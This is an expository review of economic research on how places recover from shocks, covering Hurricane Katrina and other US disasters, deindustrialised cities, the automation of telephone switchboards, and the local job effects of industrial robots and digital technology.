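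Young people may gain the most from a forced move. Deryugina and colleagues cite work by Emi Nakamura and co-authors on a natural disaster in Iceland. People who were young when it made them move had large lifetime gains in education and earnings, while those over 25 had small losses that could be due to chance. Bruce Sacerdote found that children who had to change schools because of Katrina did worse at first but later had higher test scores. In the New Orleans earnings data, however, people under 25 gained less than older residents.

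Forced movers earned more but were not necessarily better off. Most had chosen to live in New Orleans when better-paid work was available elsewhere. Deryugina and colleagues cite an estimate that moving has a fixed cost of around $300,000 for white American men, including the cost of leaving friends and familiar surroundings. Someone facing that cost might sensibly give up as much as $10,000 a year to stay, far more than the movers gained. The storm forced people to move whether or not the higher earnings were worth it to them.

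### American counties after four decades of disasters

Katrina was exceptional in its scale and in the help that followed. *The Local Economic Impact of Natural Disasters* (Roth Tran and Wilson, 2025) covers every natural disaster in US counties from 1980 to 2017 that led the president to declare a major disaster and release federal aid. Most were far smaller than Katrina, and the typical county had at least one such disaster in 8 of the 38 years.

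For each number of years h after a disaster, they estimated an equation of this form:

ln yᵢ,ₜ₊ₕ − ln yᵢ,ₜ₋₁ = βₕDᵢₜ + controls + error

Here yᵢₜ is income or another outcome in county i in year t, and Dᵢₜ is 1 if a disaster struck the county that year and 0 otherwise. The left side is approximately the percentage change in the outcome since the year before the disaster, and βₕ is the part of that change due to the disaster. The controls cover the county's earlier growth, events across its region and any other disasters that hit it in the meantime. The next table gives the estimated effects eight years after a disaster.

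| Outcome | Change relative to no disaster |
|---|---|
| Income per head | +0.5% |
| Average weekly wage | +0.6% |
| House prices | +1.3% |
| Construction employment | nearly +3% |
| Total employment | no clear change |
| Population | no clear change |

Total employment fell by about 0.1 percent in the month of the disaster, rose above its expected level for about a year and then returned to it. Arrivals and departures both fell slightly in the long run, and the two declines roughly offset each other.

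Income per head can rise without making any resident richer. Suppose half of a county's 1,000 residents earn $20,000 and the other half earn $60,000. If 50 of the lower earners leave after a flood and 50 higher earners buy the rebuilt houses, average income rises by 5 percent and the population stays the same. Roth Tran and Wilson estimate that a shift towards better-paid industries explains about a fifth of the rise in wages, though the estimate is imprecise. It would not capture richer people replacing poorer ones within the same industry. The poverty rate did not fall, although it should have if everyone's income had risen.

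The gains may also have come at other counties' expense, since construction crews and public money that go to one county are not available to another. When Roth Tran and Wilson added up the effects of disasters on all counties within 600 miles, the long-run effect on income per head was close to zero. But the margin of error is wide, and in a 2020 draft they thought the net regional effect might be negative.

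### Why older disasters did more harm

Results over a longer period are less favourable. *The Effect of Natural Disasters on Economic Activity in US Counties* (Boustan, Kahn and colleagues, 2019) covers disasters between 1930 and 2010. Severe disasters raised the rate of out-migration by 1.5 percentage points and lowered house prices and rents by 2.5 to 5 percent, while milder ones had little effect. In an earlier draft that went back to 1920, Boustan and colleagues judged that the pattern best fits a fall in local productivity and labour demand. People also left faster after disasters that revealed more about future risk.

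This result differs from Roth Tran and Wilson's partly because the two studies measure different things. The 1.5 points are net departures after severe disasters, whereas the finding of unchanged population is an average over all declared disasters. For the most damaging 1 percent, Roth Tran and Wilson's estimates also suggest a long-run population loss, but they are too imprecise to be sure. Income per head after those disasters was over 3 percent higher in the long run, which could mean that the residents who left were poorer.

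Federal aid may also explain part of the contrast. Most of the disasters in the longer record happened before the Stafford Act of 1988, which expanded and formalised federal disaster aid. When Roth Tran and Wilson extended their income data back to 1969, they found a long-run gain in income after disasters that followed the act, but none after earlier ones. The idea is plausible, but this evidence for it is weak because the difference between the two periods could be due to chance and much else changed in those decades.

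The differences between types of disaster also fit the pattern, since ordinary home insurance usually covers wind damage but not flooding. Hurricanes and tornadoes raised long-run income, while floods, which made up 60 percent of the disasters, had almost no effect. But this could also be because wind tends to do more damage, or because people are more willing to rebuild where they do not expect another disaster soon. The apparent benefit of severe disasters also depends on how one measures severity. Income rises most after the hurricanes that cause the most damage in dollars, but the strongest winds bring no long-run gain. Damage in dollars depends on what the property was worth, and greater dollar damage brings larger aid and insurance payments.

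Hurricane Katrina shows that this money can match the harm imperfectly. *Disaster (Over-)Insurance* (Bleemer and van der Klaauw, 2017) puts the total from insurers and the federal government at more than $100 billion, about as much as the physical damage. Credit reports showed that ten years later, people from New Orleans neighbourhoods that had flooded were still 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to have a mortgage than people from neighbourhoods that had stayed dry, and 7 points less likely to live in the city.

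People in the wider zone that received special tax breaks did better. Home ownership there fell by about 4 percentage points at first, but by 2015 it was about 1 point higher than in the surrounding region, and bankruptcies and foreclosures were less common. The largest benefits seem to have gone to areas near New Orleans that had escaped the worst of the flooding. Bleemer and van der Klaauw took this to suggest that many people in the zone received more than they had lost. One reason may be that states allocated the right to issue tax-exempt rebuilding bonds largely first come, first served. Officials in Louisiana and Mississippi acknowledged that some of this allocation went to less damaged areas.

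### When people rebuild

Owners need money to rebuild, but they also need a reason to do so in the same place. Roth Tran and Wilson describe research by Richard Hornbeck and Daniel Keniston, which found that even buildings that had not burned became more valuable after the Great Boston Fire of 1872. Before the fire, owners invested too little because they would not have been paid for the value a better building added to their neighbours' property. The fire made many owners rebuild at once, and each gained from the others' improvements. This can happen only in a growing city, where better buildings will find tenants.

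Roth Tran and Wilson tested that prediction on modern disasters. House prices rose after a disaster in counties where they had already been rising, but not where they had been falling. The added demand raised prices where land was scarce and raised the population where builders could easily add homes.

Japanese cities recovered from even greater destruction. According to Roth Tran and Wilson, Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that Japan's population had returned to its earlier distribution among cities within 15 years of the heavy bombing of the Second World War. Bombs destroyed homes and factories, but cities kept advantages such as good harbours. Peace also removed the danger, whereas people who have lived through a flood may expect another.

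The Dust Bowl of the 1930s, by contrast, damaged the land and left many farmhouses standing. Drought and wind stripped the topsoil from parts of the Great Plains, which could then no longer support as many farmers. In *The Enduring Impact of the American Dust Bowl* (2012), Hornbeck found that land in the most eroded counties stayed less valuable for decades, and that people adjusted mainly by leaving. Rebuilding could not help much, because these counties had lost the soil that had drawn farmers there.

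A town that loses its factories to imports is in a similar position. Its buildings are intact but its customers have gone, so replacing equipment or repairing streets does not bring back the work. If Glaeser and Gyourko are right that cheap old houses slow a city's decline, a storm that destroys those houses could speed it up.

New Orleans has features of both groups. It still had its port and its visitors after the storm, and wages rose for those who stayed, but its labour market was already weak and its population was possibly already shrinking. Twenty years later, after a great deal of aid, its population is about a quarter smaller than in 2000.

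The distinction between losing buildings and losing an economic purpose becomes circular if analysts simply infer from rebuilding that demand survived. The comparison of growing and declining counties avoids this problem because it classifies counties by house prices before the disaster. However, it covers only places that received federal aid, and it measures house prices rather than how residents fared.

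## Comparisons of industrial cities that recovered and those that did not

After losing their main industry, some cities have found new kinds of work much more successfully than others that started with just as many factories. *The World's Rust Belts* (Gagliardi, Moretti and Serafinelli, 2023) is the broadest study of why. It tracks 1,993 cities in France, West Germany, Great Britain, Italy, Japan and the United States from the peak of each country's manufacturing employment to 2010. A "city" in the study is a local labour market, which includes the suburbs that people commute from.

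### How many factory cities recovered

Gagliardi and colleagues call a city a manufacturing hub if manufacturing's share of its jobs was in the top third for its country in the peak year. They count a hub as fully recovered if its total employment then grew at least as fast as the average for cities in its country. This definition of recovery leaves out employment rates and what happened to the former factory workers.

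In the two decades before the peak, hubs grew about as fast as other cities, so the national average is a reasonable guess at how they would have grown if manufacturing had not declined. The exception is Germany, where hubs had been growing faster than other cities, so one that only matched the average afterwards had probably slowed down. Across all six countries, cities where manufacturing's share of jobs was 10 percentage points higher at the peak grew about 1.7 points more slowly per decade afterwards.

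Overall, 34 percent of the hubs recovered. Gagliardi and colleagues call this surprisingly high, since these cities had the most factory jobs to lose. But it is well below the roughly 50 percent we would expect if having many factories had made no difference. The table also shows results under a stricter definition, which counts only the top fifth of cities as hubs.

| Country | Manufacturing peak | Average job growth of all cities, per decade | Hubs that recovered (top third) | Hubs that recovered (top fifth) |
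|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 1990 | 1.2% | 47% | 36% |
| Italy | 1980 | 7.6% | 39% | 35% |
| Japan | 1990 | 3.5% | 33% | 38% |
| France | 1980 | 7.2% | 30% | 29% |
| Great Britain | 1970 | 4.2% | 28% | 18% |
| United States | 1970 | 20.3% | 17% | 6% |

American hubs have the worst record, but part of the difference may come from how the study measures recovery. An American hub that added 15 percent to its jobs every decade would count as not recovered, while a German hub needed only 1.2 percent. The study also covers four decades for American and British cities but only two for German and Japanese ones. Hubs fell further behind other cities over time, so the shorter period may make German and Japanese hubs look better. Still, American hubs did worse than British ones over the same four decades. A manufacturing share 10 points higher was associated with 3.7 points less growth per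 decade in the United States and 3.0 points less in Britain.

In the study, the 34 percent figure refers to hubs where job growth kept up with the national average. Other hubs also gained jobs, but more slowly. IZA World of Labor's *From steel to skills*, a summary by the same researchers, instead describes the 34 percent as cities where employment rose above its level before the decline.

### Cities that started out alike

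Gagliardi and colleagues show the range of outcomes by comparing pairs of hubs that had similar manufacturing shares at the peak. The last column of the next table adds back the average growth of cities in each country to show roughly how fast the number of jobs actually changed.

| City | Manufacturing share at the peak | Job growth per decade, relative to national average | Approximate actual job growth per decade |
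|---|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Ohio | 35% | +1 point | +21% |
| Toledo, Ohio | 39% | −13 points | +7% |
| Slough, England | 44% | +8 points | +12% |
| Middlesbrough, England | 44% | −17 points | −13% |
| Erlangen, Germany | 47% | +7 points | +8% |
| Wuppertal, Germany | 46% | −14 points | −13% |

By the study's definition, Columbus recovered and Toledo did not. But at these growth rates, Toledo still had about a third more jobs in 2010 than in 1970, while Columbus had more than twice as many. Middlesbrough, by contrast, lost around two-fifths of its jobs over the same period. This fits *The persistent consequences of adverse shocks* (2020), in which Patricia Rice and Anthony Venables found that the effects of the 1970s shocks on British cities largely persisted.

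Gagliardi and colleagues point out that Columbus is home to Ohio State University. But Columbus is also the state capital, and comparing two cities cannot show whether the university or being the capital mattered more. Slough is about 20 miles from London, which may explain more of its growth than its residents' education does.

Pittsburgh has gained new industries but still has far fewer people than it did before its steel, railroad and mining industries collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s. The city lost a third of its population in that collapse, but it had two research universities, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pittsburgh, and a skilled workforce that attracted employers in medicine, education and robotics. Google, Amazon, Apple and Uber have opened offices there, and the region now spends two and a half times the US average per person on research and development. These figures do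 not measure how many of the city's steelworkers found jobs in the new industries.

### Whether graduates cause recovery

Gagliardi and colleagues also measured the share of graduates in each city at the manufacturing peak for every country except Japan, which had no reliable early figures. Before the peak, cities with many graduates grew no faster than cities with few. Afterwards they grew faster, and their lead widened at an accelerating rate. This timing suggests that graduates had not simply gathered in cities that were always going to grow. It does not rule out that something else about these cities, such as pleasant surroundings, became more valuable as factories declined.

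To measure the difference that graduates made, the researchers estimated an equation of this form for each city:

job growth per decade = β × graduate share + δ × manufacturing share + other characteristics + country effect + error

β is the extra growth associated with one more percentage point of graduates, among cities in the same country with the same manufacturing share. It could be misleading if graduates had moved to cities they expected to prosper. The researchers therefore made a second set of estimates using the driving distance from each city to the nearest college that had existed 20 years before the peak. People who live near a college are more likely to have a degree, but the founders of a college built before 1950 could hardly have chosen its site because of job growth after 1970. The method predicts each city's graduate share from its distance to a college, then tests whether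 cities with higher predicted shares grew faster.

The table gives both sets of estimates of β. Each row adds a control to those in the row above.

| Control added | Direct estimate | Estimate using distance to a college |
|---|---|---|
| Country and manufacturing share | 1.02 | 1.27 |
| City size | 1.13 | 1.46 |
| Whether the area is mainly urban | 1.23 | 2.43 |
| High-tech share of manufacturing (no French data) | 1.22 | 2.95 |

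The study's headline result is that raising the graduate share by one standard deviation, about 3 percentage points, adds 9.1 points to job growth per decade. That figure uses the largest estimate in the table, 2.95, which excludes France and has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 4.7. The smallest distance-based estimate implies a gain of about 4 points, close to what the direct estimates imply. Even 4 points is a large effect, since employment in the average city grew by 7.5 percent per decade.

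Surprisingly, the distance-based estimates are higher than the direct ones. If graduates had been moving to promising cities, the direct estimates should have been too high, and using distance should have lowered them. This may be because living near a college brings other advantages, such as the jobs and public money that the college provides. Using only colleges that existed 50 years before the peak barely changes the estimates. But this is a weak check, because the number of colleges grew by just 2.6 percent between the two dates, so both versions rely on nearly the same colleges.

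Graduates do not seem to have helped cities keep manufacturing jobs. Cities with more graduates lost these jobs at least as fast as others, but gained more jobs in services such as finance, education and research. The evidence on services covers only Britain and the United States, and the distance-based estimate is imprecise.

American hubs had fewer graduates relative to the rest of their country than hubs elsewhere did, which may also explain part of their poor record. Gagliardi and colleagues calculate that if every American city had had the same share of graduates, 30 percent of American hubs would have recovered instead of 17 percent. This calculation uses an estimate nearly as large as the paper's main one, so the true effect may be smaller.

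Not every study finds that education helped. *Did the Rust Belt Become Shiny?* (Stern, Sacerdote and Feyrer, 2007) examines the loss of about 500,000 car-industry jobs and 350,000 steel jobs between 1977 and 1987, mostly in about 140 American counties. According to *Do Universities Improve Local Economic Resilience?* (Howard, Weinstein and Yang, 2022), it did not find that counties with more graduates coped better. One reason may be that the 2007 study had fewer years of data, while the advantage that Gagliardi and colleagues found took decades to build up.

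### Universities as employers

Howard and colleagues provide stronger causal evidence, but it concerns universities rather than an educated workforce in general. Between 1830 and 1930, American states built normal schools, which trained teachers, and asylums for people with mental illness. They chose sites for both in similar ways, looking for attractive land near population centres and bargaining over which towns would get which institution. Towns competed for both, and residents of Kankakee, Illinois, celebrated when it won an asylum in 1877.

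Most normal schools grew into regional universities, and by 1970 their students equalled more than a tenth of the local population, while the asylums stayed small. The university counties and the asylum counties had looked much alike in 1840 and 1920, before most of the universities grew large, so the asylum counties show how the university counties might have developed without a university.

The next table shows how much less employment grew in counties where manufacturing's initial share of jobs was 10 percentage points higher.

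| Period and area | Asylum counties | University counties |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–2018, Rust Belt states | 24 points less growth | 4 points less growth |
| 2000–2018, whole country | 12 points less growth | 2 points less growth |

The decline in factory jobs was not significantly smaller in the university counties, so the difference came mainly from other kinds of work. Population also held up better there. The evidence is limited because the Rust Belt comparison covers only 103 counties. When Howard and colleagues instead divided counties by whether they had more or less manufacturing than the median, the pattern was similar but no longer statistically significant.

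Universities help partly because they keep spending when factories close. State funding is fairly stable, and more people enrol when jobs are scarce. Howard and colleagues estimate that university spending directly accounts for about 15 percent of the protection. They consider this an underestimate because it leaves out construction and student spending. Much of the remaining benefit went to businesses with local customers. The share of adults with degrees, however, was only 2 percentage points higher in university counties in 1980, since most students left after graduating.

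These results are a reason to doubt the largest estimates by Gagliardi and colleagues. If a college supports local jobs through its own spending, cities near colleges would grow faster even if the graduates contributed nothing. Howard and colleagues also caution that the decline of manufacturing did not directly harm universities. A shock that did harm them might have a different outcome, and AI could be such a shock if it reduces the demand for graduates.

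### Industrial variety, size and location

A city with many industries is less likely to lose most of them at once. Autor and colleagues found that American areas that relied on a narrow set of industries fared worse after the surge in Chinese imports. Flint, Michigan, is an extreme case of dependence on one industry. Because car manufacturing declined, its county fell from the top fifth of American counties in 1980 to the second-lowest fifth in 2016 on The Hamilton Project's index of economic vitality (2019).

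This evidence shows only a correlation. Cities with more industries also tend to be larger, and having many industries helps little if the same shock hits them all. But a city's mix of factories does not seem to explain the advantage of having graduates. When Gagliardi and colleagues controlled for the share of high-tech manufacturing, their direct estimate of that advantage barely changed.

Large cities may recover more easily because employers and skilled workers there have more choice of each other. Couillard and Foote describe how highly educated workers in "superstar" cities become more productive by working close together, while smaller distressed areas struggle to create good jobs. But a large population does not guarantee recovery. Detroit has been losing people for fifty years, and a third of its residents live below the poverty line. Manhattan rose from the second-lowest fifth of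 counties to the top fifth on the Hamilton Project index between 1980 and 2016. Success can also make cities grow, so comparing big cities with small ones cannot isolate the effect of size on recovery.

Location may matter as much as size. *Manufacturing Employment Losses and the Economic Performance of the Industrial Heartland* (Schweitzer, 2017) compared 64 metropolitan areas in the industrial Midwest and nearby states with 95 manufacturing areas elsewhere in the country. The Midwestern group lost about 1.2 million factory jobs between 1979 and 1983 and another 1.2 million between 2001 and 2010. In both periods, areas that lost more factory jobs also did worse on other measures, including population, income and employment outside manufacturing. The damage was typically greater in the Midwestern group.

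One possible reason is that Midwestern cities were surrounded by other struggling cities, so their residents had fewer jobs to commute to and their firms had fewer financially healthy customers. But the region also had different industries and colder winters. Stern and colleagues found that the harm from losing steel and car jobs varied with a county's amenities, the features that make people want to live there. Schweitzer's comparison is correlational and does not separate these explanations.

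### Local leaders and social ties

In 1975, manufacturing employed nearly 35 percent of workers in both Youngstown, Ohio, and Allentown, Pennsylvania. Both cities relied on steel and suffered when the industry collapsed. By the early 2000s, Allentown had largely recovered, while Youngstown remained depressed. In *Why the garden club couldn't save Youngstown* (2004), a doctoral thesis that later became a book, Safford attributes the difference to the relationships among local leaders.

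A close-knit group of families had controlled Youngstown's steel industry since the 19th century and also dominated the city's social life. The city's best-connected organisation was a garden club made up mostly of businessmen's wives. When the steel industry collapsed, these connections broke down, and no other group was ready to lead. Allentown had two competing business elites, and organisations such as the Boy Scouts brought together people from different parts of the community. These contacts helped create the Lehigh Valley Partnership, a group of local chief executives that played an important part in rebuilding the economy.

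In *Why the Garden Club Couldn't Save Youngstown*, a blog post about the book, Levine gives later figures for the two cities. Median household income was $25,000 in Youngstown and $34,000 in Allentown, and the median home was worth $52,000 in Youngstown and $144,000 in Allentown. Allentown's income was low by national standards, so the city counts as a success mainly in comparison with Youngstown.

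Colvin (2010), in *Review of the Book Why the Garden Club Couldn't Save Youngstown*, finds Safford's account convincing but raises two doubts. First, Allentown is about 75 miles from New York and Philadelphia, which were much better cities to be near in the 1980s and 1990s than Pittsburgh and Cleveland, which are about as far from Youngstown. Southeastern Pennsylvania as a whole was also reviving. Second, the evidence on social ties is open to interpretation, because Youngstown's business leaders were more tightly connected to one another, and one could just as easily have expected this to help them.

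A comparison of only two cities cannot separate the effect of social ties from that of location. Safford also relied on interviews with local leaders who already knew how events had turned out, which may have affected how they remembered their earlier cooperation. Social ties are a plausible cause of recovery, but testing this would require measuring them in many cities before a crisis and then seeing which cities recovered.

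### How comparisons of cities can mislead

The best and worst performers among 50 similar cities will differ in dozens of ways. One might have a better mayor, a bigger university or a newer airport, and any of these could look like the cause even if the outcome was due to luck. The pairs of cities above have this problem because Gagliardi and colleagues chose them to show contrasting results. Their main estimates avoid it by including every city with suitable data, whatever happened to it later.

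City boundaries can also distort comparisons. Cities in the South and West often include areas that would be separate suburbs in the Northeast, as *Are the Spatial Concentrations of Core-City and Suburban Poverty Converging* (2021) explains. Families who move to new housing on the outskirts therefore stay in such a city's population count, whereas they would drop out of a northeastern city's. Columbus makes up a larger share of its metropolitan area than most of the Rust Belt cities in that study do, so comparing city populations could make it look more successful than it is.

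Using whole metropolitan areas only partly solves this problem. Gagliardi and colleagues keep the boundaries fixed over time, but for American cities they use the 1990 boundaries, from two decades after the manufacturing peak. By then, growing cities had spread into counties that were once rural. Including those counties from the start may exaggerate the growth of successful cities.

The choice of starting date also affects these comparisons. *When Did Deindustrialization Start?* (2025), a study of the Detroit area, argues that the beginning of industrial decline depends on whether one looks at a city, a region or the whole country. Gagliardi and colleagues measure every American city from 1970, when national manufacturing employment peaked in their data. A city that had already lost many of its factories by then would start from a lower base, so its growth after 1970 would look better than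 its full history.

Finally, a city can appear to recover because new residents replace old ones. Total employment then rises, as it did in the American areas exposed to Chinese imports, but the former factory workers gain little. Gagliardi and colleagues note that a city with many graduates may attract more of them because it has better schools and restaurants, so some of the growth they measure could come from newcomers.

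A rapid rise in the share of graduates would be one sign of such a change, but it was uncommon in the four Rust Belt cities covered by *Are the Spatial Concentrations of Core-City and Suburban Poverty Converging*. Between 2000 and 2015, the national share of adults over 25 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree rose by 3.0 percentage points, and the share with a graduate or professional degree rose by 2.4 points. Of the four cities, only Buffalo exceeded the national increase, and only for graduate and professional degrees. Newcomers without degrees could still have replaced existing residents.

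## Local effects of earlier automation

When imports or a plant closure destroy jobs, the town usually loses the employer's business as well. Automation often leaves the employer in place, producing as much as before with fewer workers. Local suppliers keep a customer and the local government keeps a taxpayer, which could make recovery easier. Some places did recover more easily, but American areas with many industrial robots lost jobs in shops and construction as well as in factories.

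### Telephone operators

Until the late 1910s, operators connected nearly all American telephone calls by hand, plugging wires into a switchboard. In 1920 about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women did this job. Operators made up about half the workforce of AT&T, then the country's largest employer. Each new subscriber could call every existing one, so the work became harder as the network grew. An exchange with 1,000 telephones has about 500,000 possible connections, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. AT&T therefore began to install mechanical switches. The caller turned a dial, which sent electrical pulses to the exchange, where a machine completed the circuit.

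Cities changed over at different times, often for reasons that had little to do with local jobs. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences to measure what the machines did. They compared 261 cities that had switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that had not, all with at most 100,000 people in 1920. Their basic equation is:

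Yᵢⱼₜ = β × Postᵢₜ + city effect + year effect + controls + error

Here Y is an outcome, such as the employment rate, for women of age j in city i and census year t. Postᵢₜ is 1 if the city has switched and 0 otherwise. Each age has its own city and year effects. β is the change in the outcome after the switch, relative to cities that had not switched. The controls let large and small cities follow different trends, because large cities tended to switch first. The number of young operators fell by 50 to 80 percent almost immediately, which removed nearly 2 percent of young women's jobs.

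Feigenbaum and Gross followed women who were already operators by finding them in the next census, ten years later. Because many had married and changed their names, they used family trees that volunteers had compiled on the website FamilySearch. They traced about 27,000 operators, fewer than one in five, so they gave more weight to the kinds of women who were hard to trace. They compared each operator with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood. The table shows the effect of the switch after ten years, in percentage points.

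| Outcome | All operators | Operators aged 26 or over at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8 | −13 |
| In another job in the telephone industry | +1 | +2 |
| Working at all | −4 | −7 |

The average effect is modest partly because many of these women would have stopped working anyway. Only 41 percent of all women in the sample, operators or not, had a job ten years later. The older operators were more likely to have made a career of the work, and more than half of those who lost that work because of the switch ended up with no job. They also became more likely to move away.

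Women who kept working tended to end up in occupations that typically paid about 5 percent less than those of operators in cities that had not switched. The census did not record wages until 1940, so this figure compares the usual pay in each occupation and misses any loss of pay within an occupation. Feigenbaum and Gross also cite a government survey of 78 women who had lost operator jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked in other industries. Many of the 78 had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

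### The young women who came next

Women who reached working age after the switch did much better. Employment among women aged 16 to 25 was an estimated 0.03 percentage points higher than it would have been without the switch, although the share working as operators fell by 0.66 points. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9, so employment could have fallen by as much as operator jobs did, but this is unlikely.

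The next table shows where young women worked instead. The figures are percentage-point changes in the share of working women in each occupation.

| Occupation | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.9 | −1.2 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.5 | +0.6 |

The older group moved mostly into office work that paid about as well as switchboard work. The younger group moved mostly into restaurant work, and their typical occupation paid about 2 percent less.

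Feigenbaum and Gross think that incumbent operators did worse because they had spent years building skills that suddenly lost their value. A 35-year-old operator had seniority and expertise that no other employer would pay for, while a 15-year-old could still learn to type. High turnover also helps explain the difference, since up to 40 percent of operators left each year. AT&T would soon have had to fill many of the lost jobs with new recruits, who had no career to lose and could apply elsewhere. Local employment thus recovered largely through a new generation of workers, as it later did in areas exposed to Chinese imports.

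It is less clear why other employers had work for them. If the young women had crowded into existing jobs, wages should have fallen. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall, but their wage data are too limited to rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. The women do not seem to have taken jobs from other groups either, because their share of secretarial and restaurant jobs stayed the same. Better telephone service did not create the jobs either. Telephone companies usually raised their prices after the switch, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone.

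The remaining explanation is that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries in the same city. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients. This is good evidence of new kinds of office work, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no such pattern in restaurants, where most of the younger women's new jobs were. New kinds of work can therefore explain only part of the recovery.

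The recovery also depended on the local economy. Young women's employment did fall after the switch in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest. Job losses also seem to have outweighed new jobs in manufacturing cities, perhaps because factories there mostly hired men.

### Industrial robots in the United States

An industrial robot is a machine that works without an operator and can be reprogrammed for different manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing. This excludes single-purpose equipment such as looms and cranes. Between 1993 and 2007, the United States added about one robot for every thousand workers. The car industry uses 38 percent of all industrial robots.

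Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated how these robots affected employment in 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. They measured each zone's exposure with the shift-share formula, combining the zone's initial mix of 19 industries with the growth of robots per worker in each industry. They used growth figures from European countries that were ahead of the United States in robotics, to keep problems specific to American industries, such as bad labour relations, from distorting the estimate. Autor and colleagues took a similar step for the same reason in their work on Chinese imports.

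One more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 percent, relative to a zone with no new robots. The fall in employment equals about six jobs lost per robot. Some of these jobs were in construction, shops and personal services, which lost customers when factory workers lost their pay.

These areas were probably not already in decline. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no link between a zone's later exposure to robots and its employment or wages between 1970 and 1990. The estimates also hold when they exclude the car industry. They do not seem to reflect Chinese competition either, because the manufacturing industries that adopted the most robots tended to face less growth in Chinese imports than others.

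These are relative effects, so they leave out gains that reach other areas. When a car plant installs robots, drivers everywhere can benefit from cheaper cars, and the plant's owners may live elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to add these gains. With them included, the estimated loss shrinks from six jobs per robot to 3.3, and the estimated fall in the national employment ratio shrinks to about 0.2 percentage points.

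The data end in 2007, like those of the first study of Chinese imports, so they cannot show whether the exposed areas later recovered.

### Germany and Austria

Robots had a different effect in Germany. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and co-authors found that new service jobs offset the losses in manufacturing, and that young people entering the labour market bore much of the adjustment. The pattern was nearly the reverse for telephone operators, who had more trouble finding work than those who entered the labour market after them. One possible reason is that a factory that adds robots gradually can shrink its workforce by hiring fewer school-leavers, while a telephone exchange needed its operators until the day it was automated and few of them afterwards.

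Young people also made most of the adjustment in Austria, by moving. *Robotization, internal migration and rural decline* (Bekhtiar, 2025) covers 158 Austrian commuting zones between 2003 and 2016, when robots rose from about 1.0 to 2.5 per thousand workers. Austrians must register their address, so the migration records cover nearly everyone, including young people who have never had a job. Most earlier migration studies had to infer moves from population changes and could not show where people went.

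Bekhtiar estimates that one more robot per thousand workers caused net migration from rural areas to cities equal to 0.61 percent of the working-age population. Robot density rose by about 1.5 per thousand, which implies a loss of about 0.9 percent. Rural areas lost 3.6 percent of their working-age population to cities over the period, so robots would account for about a quarter of that loss.

That figure depends heavily on the method. As in the American study, Bekhtiar used robot adoption in other rich countries to isolate the effect of better technology. With this correction, one more robot per thousand workers leads to total net departures of 1.10 percent of the working-age population, compared with an estimate of −0.01 percent, or essentially no effect, without it. Bekhtiar argues that the uncorrected figure is misleading because thriving firms buy more robots and also give people reasons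 to stay. This is plausible, but trends abroad explain only about a third of Austria's robot adoption, and the one-quarter figure assumes that the rest had the same effect. That figure also extrapolates to the whole country from a comparison between areas.

The estimated departures are also surprisingly large compared with the job losses. The same increase in robots lowered the share of working-age people with a manufacturing job by only about half a percentage point. Unless the migration estimate is too high, many of those who left must have worked outside manufacturing or not at all.

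People aged 15 to 34 accounted for 61 percent of the extra moves to cities, and children under 15 for another 20 percent. People over 50 hardly moved. Workers without a university degree accounted for 83 percent of the fall in the rural working-age population. In the United States, by contrast, graduates are the most likely to leave after job losses. The difference may be because robots mainly replace less-educated workers. Rural populations shrank because more people left, whereas the main change in American areas exposed to Chinese imports was that fewer people moved in. Bekhtiar's data show that the villages lost people, but not whether those who left found better work, so it is unclear whether they recovered.

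### Digital technologies

In their chapter of the OECD Employment Outlook 2026, Barreto and colleagues examine a wide range of digital technologies, including robotics and artificial intelligence. Regions with greater exposure to these technologies gained jobs overall, and the gains lasted. Most of the new jobs were in business services and non-routine occupations.

However, regions lost jobs where the exposed industries, such as computer and machinery manufacturing, relied heavily on routine manual work. These losses were concentrated in low-wage industries, while the gains were spread evenly across high- and low-wage ones. Barreto and colleagues infer that digital technology mostly raises demand for workers but replaces them in routine manual jobs. Migration between regions contributed very little to the gains between 2012 and 2017. As after trade shocks, most of the change came from people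 entering or leaving work, and joblessness rose persistently among former manufacturing workers.

These results provide little evidence about generative AI. The exposure measure uses patent applications from 2012 to 2021, and the employment data end in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. The researchers match patents to industries by comparing the text of each patent with industry descriptions. This shows what inventors worldwide were working on, but not whether firms in a particular region bought the technology or used it to replace workers. Exposed regions also tend to be urban, with more graduates and large, high-wage employers, so technology may not have caused all of the gain.

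The result for routine manual work may not apply to generative AI either, because AI systems can now do many tasks that are neither routine nor manual. Regions that gained from earlier digital tools could lose if a later technology replaces the business services that grew there.

### What decides whether local jobs return

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, a new machine takes over tasks that people used to do, so an industry needs fewer workers for each unit of output. The machine also lowers costs, so customers buy more and the industry needs more people for the remaining tasks. In a simplified version, workers do 100 equal tasks and robots take over 10. Employment then falls by 10 percent if sales stay the same, or by about 6 percent if sales rise by 4 percent. Sales must rise by about 11 percent to bring all the jobs back.

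American industries that adopted robots expanded their output between 1992 and 2007, but not enough to prevent employment from falling. Even when cheaper products create jobs, those jobs may be elsewhere. Lower car prices leave households across the country with more money to spend, while the lost welding jobs are all near the car plants. This helps explain why the estimated national loss from robots is about half the local loss.

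If demand for the product does not restore the lost jobs, new tasks may create others. Telephone service did not become cheaper after automation, but young women kept working because offices and restaurants hired them. New tasks help a place only if they appear there and suit the people who need work. Such tasks appeared within a few years in most cities, but apparently not where local employers mainly hired men or had little reason to hire anyone.

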